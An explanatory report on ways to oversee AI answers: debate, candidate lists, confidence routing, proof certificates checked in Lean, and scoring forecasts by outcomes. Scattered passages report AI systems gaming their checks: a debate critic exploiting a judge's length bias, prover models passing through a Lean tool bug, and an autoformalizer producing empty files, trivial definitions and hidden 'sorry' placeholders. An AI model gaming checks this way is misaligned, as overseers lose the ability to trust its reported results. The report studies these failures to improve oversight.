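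Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy for all five types of judge tested, with a gap of 19 percentage points for one type. However, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the best-known experiments assigned the adviser the wrong answer half of the time. Deferring to such an adviser is no better than guessing, so these experiments compared debate with a weak alternative. When Recchia and colleagues published, they knew of no test in which human judges did better with debate or any similar method than with a leading AI that argues for the answer it believes.

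The newest test with human judges has the same weakness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

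In the debate group, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51% to 49%. Some of the debate group's improvement may be regression to the mean, since it started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also be chance, because the groups probably had about 90 and 80 people, judging by the percentages. But in another group, which read debates before discussing them, the share rose from 52% to 63%. That rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes luck a less likely explanation for the first group's rise.

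Carro and colleagues got the highest accuracy, 65%, by combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right, since those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were correct about 74% of the time. Even so, ratings would be very noisy if people were wrong on more than a third of two-choice questions.

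Carro and colleagues found that reading debates did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Elasky and colleagues have a plausible explanation for such mixed results. In their version, one AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judges the solution. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it rejects, so the comparison with a single adviser is fairer. The critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that counts right and wrong solutions equally. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the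 judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them.

Where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In terms of the break-even rule, the critic raised the share of errors caught without raising the share of correct outputs overturned. Telling the judge to be more suspicious could not do this. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test both conditions before relying on a critic.

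Debate may matter more during training, when the model has thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

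But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge was biased towards long arguments, so in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that training by debate without such restrictions probably leads to hacking the judge by default. The limit worked for a known bias in a judge they could test against an answer key. A developer who trains on questions without known answers would have more trouble noticing that a critic was winning by exploiting the judge.

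*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weak judge can check. This is meant to meet the first condition for debate to favour the truth, but it still depends on such points existing.

### Candidate lists and smaller questions

A reviewer could see several possible answers, or work through a series of easier questions, instead of hearing arguments. Two related projects tested both aids on a wide range of tasks.

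In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied more than 420 people, using 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long texts, factual claims and deception. On the questions where the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28% to 38%, which was about the AI's own accuracy. People improved by 17 points on questions the AI had got right but by only 5 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong, so they had mostly learned to agree with the AI.

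In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI, such as spotting lies, unsafe plans and biased answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three people for each item. These combined answers were right on 62.5% of the items, while Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

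Shi and colleagues measure two quantities:

- the *opportunity* is the share of items on which the AI is wrong and people are right;
- the *risk* is the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong.

Without help, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, would add the opportunity to the AI's accuracy, raising it from 65.3% to 78.0%. People's answers were more useful for this than a second AI's. A perfect router between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached only 74.9% on the held-out test items, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more.

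When people saw a list of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. Two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, as shown here for 1,000 items.

| | Without help | With a candidate list |
|---|---|---|
| People right, of the 653 items the AI got right | 498 | 546 |
| People right, of the 347 items the AI got wrong | 127 | 71 |
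| People right overall | 625 | 617 |
| Right with a perfect router | 780 | 724 |

With the list, people's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy rose almost as much on the items the AI got right, but that doesn't help an overseer, because the AI already had the right answer. An organization that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the list made little difference, even though it removed over two-fifths of the useful corrections.

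An aid can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In another condition, Gemini split each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. People's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone.

These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for part of the change. They also can't show which aid is better, since each used a different model. But the pattern was the same for both aids, including in cases where mistakes are dangerous. Unaided people recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, while people with the list recognized 81.2% and people with the smaller questions recognized 84.9%. People with either aid were better at recognizing safe plans.

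Xu and colleagues found that people tended to fix on the first suggestion in a list, which could mislead them if the AI's favourite comes first. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the AI's confidence, but this did not solve the problem. In a lie-detection test, when the AI's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right candidate only 11% of the time. A random choice would have found it at least a third of the time. The AI may have explained its favourite more persuasively, or the same features may have misled both people and the AI.

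Smaller questions can also fail for other reasons. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work again. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, splitting helped with long texts and factual searches, which break up naturally, but not with deception. The model was given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something. It produced smaller questions about gardening, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A person who splits the task by hand could avoid this mistake, but would need to know beforehand what kind of error to look for. The results for individual tasks rest on few questions, since the test set had only 122 across all eight sources.

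### Routing by confidence

If showing people the AI's answer spoils their judgement, a system could collect the person's answer and the AI's separately, then choose between them. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggested that this could work well. The usual rule is to use the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and the person's answer otherwise.

Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing by routing questions between an AI and people. On the test set, the AI alone was right on 68.9% of questions and people on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to show whether such a gain was due to chance. Even a perfect router could have gained only about nine points, because the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of questions.

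The AI's low confidence was a poor reason to ask a person instead. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 38% of the time, while unaided people were right only 28% of the time, because the questions were hard for everyone. In the tests of deception, the AI was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so its confidence could not be used to decide which questions to send to people.

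Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement because people and the AI were about equally good. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairs of people and models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

A router has to meet the same break-even condition as an overseer. In 1,000 of their items, switching from the AI to people corrects an error on 127 and creates one on 155. A router that switches half of the first group and 40% of the second corrects about 64 errors and creates 62. To come close to the possible gain of 127, it would need a signal that separates the two groups almost perfectly.

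The available signals are much weaker. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For people's answers, agreement among the three raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time. Shi and colleagues also tried to predict errors from the internal workings of an open model, but no method worked consistently.

Improving an AI's calibration doesn't necessarily help decide which cases to route to the AI and which to a person. A model that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases it is more likely to get right. Routing requires confidence that varies with the chance of being right, as well as information about whether a person would do better.

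A router also cannot compensate when an aid has made people's judgement more like the AI's. Most of the improvement from the aids came on items where the router would have used the AI's answer anyway. On the items the AI got wrong, the router and rater together were 7.2 points less accurate when raters had seen the candidate list.

Shi and colleagues think a better aid would show people evidence without the AI's conclusion. They cite fact-checking work by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice. They want both ideas tested on answers that are wrong but confident, because a router that goes by confidence would never send those to a person.

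## Checking a proof or certificate instead of the answer

Few people can tell by looking whether 8,051 is prime. But if an AI says it isn't and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone with a calculator can multiply them to confirm the answer. The factors are a certificate, which is extra output that lets anyone verify an answer by a routine check, without knowing how the AI found it. The overseer doesn't need to trust the AI or have any intuition about prime numbers.

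An overseer who accepts only answers with valid certificates never accepts a wrong answer. The AI may sometimes have the right answer but fail to produce a certificate. The overseer can then treat the answer as unproved and ask again, which takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Proving that a plan is the best one

One pair of factors is enough to show that a number isn't prime. For a large class of problems, multiplication and addition are also enough to check a proof that a plan is the best possible, even though that is a claim about every other plan, including those nobody has thought of.

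Suppose a factory makes *x* tonnes of white paint, which earns $3,000 a tonne, and *y* tonnes of red, which earns $2,000. The manager wants to maximize the profit in thousands of dollars, 3*x* + 2*y*, within these limits:

- *x* + *y* ≤ 4, because each tonne takes a day on the mixer and there are four days;
- *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, because a tonne of white takes one drum of pigment, a tonne of red takes three, and there are six drums;
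- *x* ≤ 3, because customers will buy only three tonnes of white;
- *x* and *y* can't be negative.

An AI proposes *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, for a profit of $11,000. The manager can check that the plan takes four days and six drums and makes three tonnes of white, so it stays within every limit. This proves that the factory can earn $11,000, but not that this is the most it can earn.

The certificate for that second claim is an instruction to double the first limit and add the third. Doubling the first gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and adding *x* ≤ 3 gives

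3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left side is the profit, so no plan within the limits can earn more than $11,000. The AI's plan earns exactly that, so it is optimal.

To find such a certificate, a solver multiplies the three limits by numbers *u*, *v* and *w*, none of them negative, and adds them up:

(*u* + *v* + *w*)*x* + (*u* + 3*v*)*y* ≤ 4*u* + 6*v* + 3*w*.

If *u* + *v* + *w* is at least 3 and *u* + 3*v* is at least 2, the left side is at least as large as the profit, so the right side is a ceiling on profit. Finding the lowest ceiling is a second optimization problem, called the dual of the first. Here *u* = 2, *v* = 0 and *w* = 1 give a ceiling of 11. When all the limits and the goal are weighted sums, as they are here, and a best plan exists, the lowest ceiling always equals the best plan's value. This result, known as strong duality, guarantees that a certificate exists. Nobody could check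 a certificate with a million variables by hand, but a program far simpler than the solver could check it.

A multiplier doesn't always equal what relaxing its limit would earn. An extra day of mixing would earn nothing, even though the mixer limit has a multiplier of 2, because the plan has also used up the pigment and the demand for white. Adding two-thirds of the pigment limit to seven-thirds of the demand limit proves the same ceiling of 11 without using the mixer limit.

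### When the ceiling and the plan don't meet

Many plans have to use whole numbers. For example, a van can't carry half a parcel. If the van can carry 100 kilograms and there are three parcels of 40 kilograms each, the best load is two parcels, or 80 kilograms. But the van's capacity only proves that no load can exceed 100 kilograms, so even the best possible plan falls 20% short of the proven limit.

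A solver can close the gap with a further argument: the three parcels together weigh 120 kilograms, so the van can carry at most two, which lowers the ceiling to 80. Solvers add many such rules and also split problems into cases, such as plans with a certain parcel and plans without it. The number of cases can become enormous, and nobody knows a type of certificate that stays short for every such problem. Solvers therefore often stop early and report the remaining difference, called the optimality gap.

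When the aim is to minimize something, the solver proves a lower bound, a value that no solution can go below. If an AI's delivery route is 105 kilometres long, and the solver has proved that no route is shorter than 100, the AI's route is at most 5% longer than the shortest. The 5% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the AI's route may even be the shortest.

The gap also limits what an overseer could gain from an override. A dispatcher who dislikes the 105-kilometre route could save at most five kilometres by replacing it. With a gap of 1%, looking for a better route is hardly worth the time, and the only good reason to override is a fact the solver didn't have, such as a closed bridge.

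### How a computer checks a proof

Adding up limits proves only one kind of claim, but a program called a proof assistant can check mathematical proofs in general. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which appeared in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics by reducing the need for people to repeatedly check proofs by hand.

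A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as Lean code. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The rest of Lean helps people write proofs, and mistakes in it do no harm as long as the kernel checks the result. A reviewer also has to check that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't use "sorry", which marks a step the writer left out.

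The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues fixed the kernel within an hour of getting a report that isolated the problem. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

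A second checker is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialized in security had found further bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs were found by a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker catches errors in ordinary use.

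*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that have come with Lean since October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to share the same bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

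Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but some AI-written proofs have relied on one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three such proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They passed because of a bug in one of Lean's proof-writing tools, which could report success for a theorem the kernel had never properly checked. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding holes in the checker, just as training on human ratings can reward a model for exploiting raters' habits.

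A routine check can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes a mathematician's attempt to check it. The check ran out of memory and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

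### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model tackled 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena.

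This is weaker evidence for machine checking than it looks. A single mistake caused all three withdrawals, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without code. The better argument for machine checking is that the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, including one with the wrong sign.

That protection covers only what the code states. By Xena's count, 290 of OpenAI's theorems come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to a paper could easily assume it does.

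Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may not follow the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot quietly corrected the mistake, so Lean accepted the translation even though the written proof was wrong.

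Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the paper gives a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves, though they don't say that the paper is wrong. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found the same kind of mismatch between Anthropic's code and the papers it draws on, but no mathematical error in either.

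Computer checking can also find errors that human reviewers have missed. In October, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many mistakes in the published articles, most of them minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). Axiom's proof avoids the problem by taking a different route.

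The mathematicians were right about the theorem even where their argument failed, so their intuition about what was true was more reliable than their checking of a very long proof.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Nobody has to read Axiom's 43 million lines to know that the proof is valid. But somebody does have to read the statement it proves, because the kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives this example:

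for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

A formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but doesn't exclude 0 is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove than the intended one.

The same danger exists in software, where a formal specification describes what a program must do and a proof shows that the program does it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls such a specification unsound, because it permits behaviour that the user doesn't want. A specification that required each item to be strictly larger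 than the one before would be incomplete, because it would reject a correctly sorted list with a repeated item. No program can check that a specification matches the user's intention, since only the user knows what that is.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in a few lines, but Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the rare groups on the list. According to Xena, the proof's existence is the strongest evidence that these definitions are right, and its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, because a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, since extra groups on the list would only make the theorem easier to prove.

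When an automatic check rules out one kind of bad statement, another kind can easily pass. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that translates published theorems into Lean. The system's developers first found that an empty file passes Lean's checks. When they required a definition, the system defined a "congruent number" as simply "true". After they tightened the rule, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem. Later files hid the placeholder "sorry" inside a definition, or proved only half of a two-way claim.

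Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, tested whether AI could translate 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level, along with their proofs, into Lean without changing their meaning. For each theorem, experts approved a set of simpler statements that together mean the same thing. A translation passed only if it implied all of these statements and they together implied it. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the theorems (about 110), but only about 20 of those translations (11.2% of all the theorems) also had the same meaning as the original.

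The test is strict enough that a single unnecessary assumption makes a translation fail, and stronger models have come out since then. But the test's verdicts matched those of human experts 98.8% of the time. Its main limitation is that it needs a correct formal version of the theorem to start from, which someone using AI to translate a new theorem doesn't have.

People also make these mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, and confirmed 398 serious defects, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. A prover can derive anything from contradictory assumptions. Many of the variants overlap, so this count doesn't give an error rate. Some defects come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives 0.

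In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found a much higher rate of faulty specifications in a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks. They judged 80 of the human-written specifications faulty, and the benchmark's creators accepted all 80 findings. A common mistake was to write "and" where the specification needed "if". For example, "if the list has any items, return the largest" is a sensible rule, but "the list has items and the program returns the largest" is impossible to satisfy when the list is empty.

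AI systems still proved programs correct against many of the faulty specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 34 of them, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi K2.5 for 24. Each proof is valid, so an overseer who saw only that it had passed would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Claude wrote better specifications than the benchmark's creators. It judged 10 of its own specifications faulty in a first run and 2 after receiving some written guidance, and Sosso and colleagues found its judgements reliable when they inspected them. This is far better than the result for research-level theorems, probably because stating what a short program should do is easier than expressing a theorem that depends on many specialized definitions.

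Their audit also suggests a way to find faulty specifications, which is to compare each one with a second, separately written specification. This exposed most of the faulty ones, while trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half. When two specifications disagree, they treat some input differently, so the overseer can answer a concrete question, such as what the program should return for an empty list, instead of judging pages of formal logic. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both specifications share.

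To check a single statement, *AIProver* (2026) has an AI match each clause of the English theorem to a part of the formal one. The AI then looks for anything in the formal version that isn't in the English. According to its instructions, people tend to skip this second step. An overseer who knows enough Lean to read the statement could follow the same procedure.

### Questions that have no certificate

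A proof can only show what follows from its premises, and many of the questions people ask AI depend on facts that nobody has yet. Today's weather data can't prove where a hurricane will be on Friday. A biopsy may settle a diagnosis, but only by adding new evidence about the patient, and many conditions have no definitive test. The effects of a policy are even harder to establish, because even years later nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A randomized trial can estimate the average effect but can't prove it.

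Parts of such answers can still have certificates. A hospital could require a diagnostic AI to cite the laboratory results it relies on, and a nurse could confirm in seconds that they are in the patient's record. This would catch invented results but wouldn't show that the diagnosis was right, since the same results may fit several diseases.

Even the paint factory's certificate shows that the plan is best only if the profit estimates are right and the list of limits is complete. If white paint earned less than about $667 a tonne instead of the estimated $3,000, the factory would earn more by making two tonnes of red and no white. If the manager had forgotten a contract to deliver 1.5 tonnes of red, the AI's plan would break it, and the factory could earn at most $7,500 while keeping the contract. The certificate would pass the check in both cases. It saves the manager from looking for a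 better plan, which leaves more time to ask whether any limits are missing. The manager can test the profit estimates only against what the paint actually earns.

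## Judging a system by its record of outcomes

Where no certificate exists, an overseer can still check an AI's answers against what later happens. A bank can compare an AI's loan forecasts with repayments, and a weather office can compare its forecasts with the weather. The overseer doesn't have to follow the AI's reasoning or know much about the subject, but does need a fair way to score the answers and enough cases that resemble future ones.

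### Scoring a probability

One day's weather can't prove a forecast of an 80% chance of rain right or wrong. Over many forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

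Forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they really believe. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecast of 80% costs 0.04 when it rains and 0.64 when it doesn't, or 0.16 on average. A forecast of 100% costs nothing four times out of five and 1 the fifth time, or 0.20 on average. In general, reporting *p* when the true chance is *q* has an average cost of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

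The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some sensible-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event that is 80% likely, the average penalty would be 0.32 for an honest forecast of 80% but only 0.20 for an exaggerated forecast of 100%. A developer who trained an AI on that score would teach it to be overconfident.

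A good Brier score can also be meaningless when the event is rare. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every output a 0% chance of being harmful scores 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, although it never catches a harmful output. Evaluators need to compare the monitor's score with that of a trivial forecast on the same cases.

### Calibration and information

To measure calibration, an overseer groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the event happened in each group. The US National Hurricane Center does this for its forecasts of tropical cyclone formation. Every six hours, its forecasters estimate the probability, in steps of 10%, that each patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, found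 that the Center's two-day probabilities for the Atlantic were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. Seven-day probabilities of 10% to 30% were also too low.

Small deviations can be luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 50 independent forecasts of 70%, the event could easily happen in 57% to 83% of them. The Center issued 664 Atlantic forecasts of this kind in 2025, but they were far from independent. A patch that forecasters watch for five days gets about 20 forecasts, and most of them share the same outcome.

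Calibrated forecasts can still differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.09, where lower is better.

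The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score separates into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far the frequency of rain in each group of forecasts differs from the overall frequency. It is zero for the first forecaster and 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12 for the second. Neither forecaster has any calibration error.

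Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor resolution. If events that an AI calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time, the overseer can read "90%" as "70%". But if the AI gives every event a 30% chance, relabelling can't make its forecasts useful, because they don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

### Fair comparisons

Developers usually begin by testing a system on past cases that they kept out of its training. In 2025, an AI model from the European weather centre ECMWF predicted hurricanes' paths well but, according to Local 10, predicted their strength worse than a simple baseline built from past storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI system that learns to correct the first one's errors. ECMWF tested the second system on 2025 storms kept out of its training, and Local 10 reports that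 the error in strength fell by a factor of three.

Held-back cases lose their value if developers use them repeatedly. If developers test 20 versions of a system on the same 400 cases, and every version is right 90% of the time, the best scorer will probably score about 93%. This happens because choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as in the optimizer's curse. Developers need a second set that they use only once, after choosing a version.

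An organization can also run a new system alongside the old one on live cases without acting on the new system's answers. The developers can't know the outcomes in advance, and neither system gets easier cases because both face the same ones. Suppose the old system is right in 920 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the new one in 940. If they had faced separate sets of 1,000 cases, that gap could easily be luck. But if they faced the same cases and disagreed on only 60, of which the new system got 40 right, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 100 tries.

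Running systems side by side works only if the outcome becomes known whatever anyone decides, so the selective-labels problem rules it out for bail and loans. It also can't show what happens when people act on the new system's advice. To find that out, an organization has to randomly assign cases to be handled with or without the system and compare the results, as the child-protection trials did. Such trials have to be large. A trial needs about 6,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 5% to 4%.

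### How the Center scores hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is close to ideal for judging a system by its record of outcomes, because a forecast doesn't affect the storm's path and every forecast can be checked within five days.

The Center issues an official forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Afterwards, its staff reconstruct the storm's actual path, which they call the best track. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best track, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed.

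To allow for the difficulty of the storms, the Center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline for storm tracks is a simple model that uses the behavior of past storms and the motion of the current storm, but no data about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecasts were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average and the baseline by 190.6, which gives a skill of 72%.

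When the Center compares forecasts, it counts only the occasions when all of them were available. Many models finish running too late for the forecaster to use, so the Center takes the previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and scores that. This lets it compare models and forecasters on equally recent information.

### DeepMind against the official forecast

The table gives average errors in 2025 for the official forecast and Google DeepMind's model, as reported by Cangialosi and colleagues. Track errors are in nautical miles and intensity errors in knots.

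| Forecast | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| Track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Intensity, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Intensity, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

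DeepMind usually predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast did. The report describes DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic as slight, but its three-day forecast error there was 18% smaller. It had no such advantage in predicting strength, and the official forecast was better at every range in the eastern Pacific.

The five-day figures rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm, so DeepMind's slightly larger five-day track error in the Atlantic could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the model wasn't yet available.

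DeepMind's track forecasts were mostly more accurate than the Center's official ones, which were a strong benchmark. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that the official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024, the last season before the Center used these AI models. The official forecasts also combined forecasters' judgment with many models. From late June 2025, forecasters could consult AI models as well, though some weren't reliably available in time.

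From 2023 to 2025, the best of the older hurricane models had about 5% less skill than the official forecast at most ranges in the Atlantic. But the 2025 track errors show that the official forecast did not surpass DeepMind's model, so Hogsett's statement in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpasses any individual model is no longer true.

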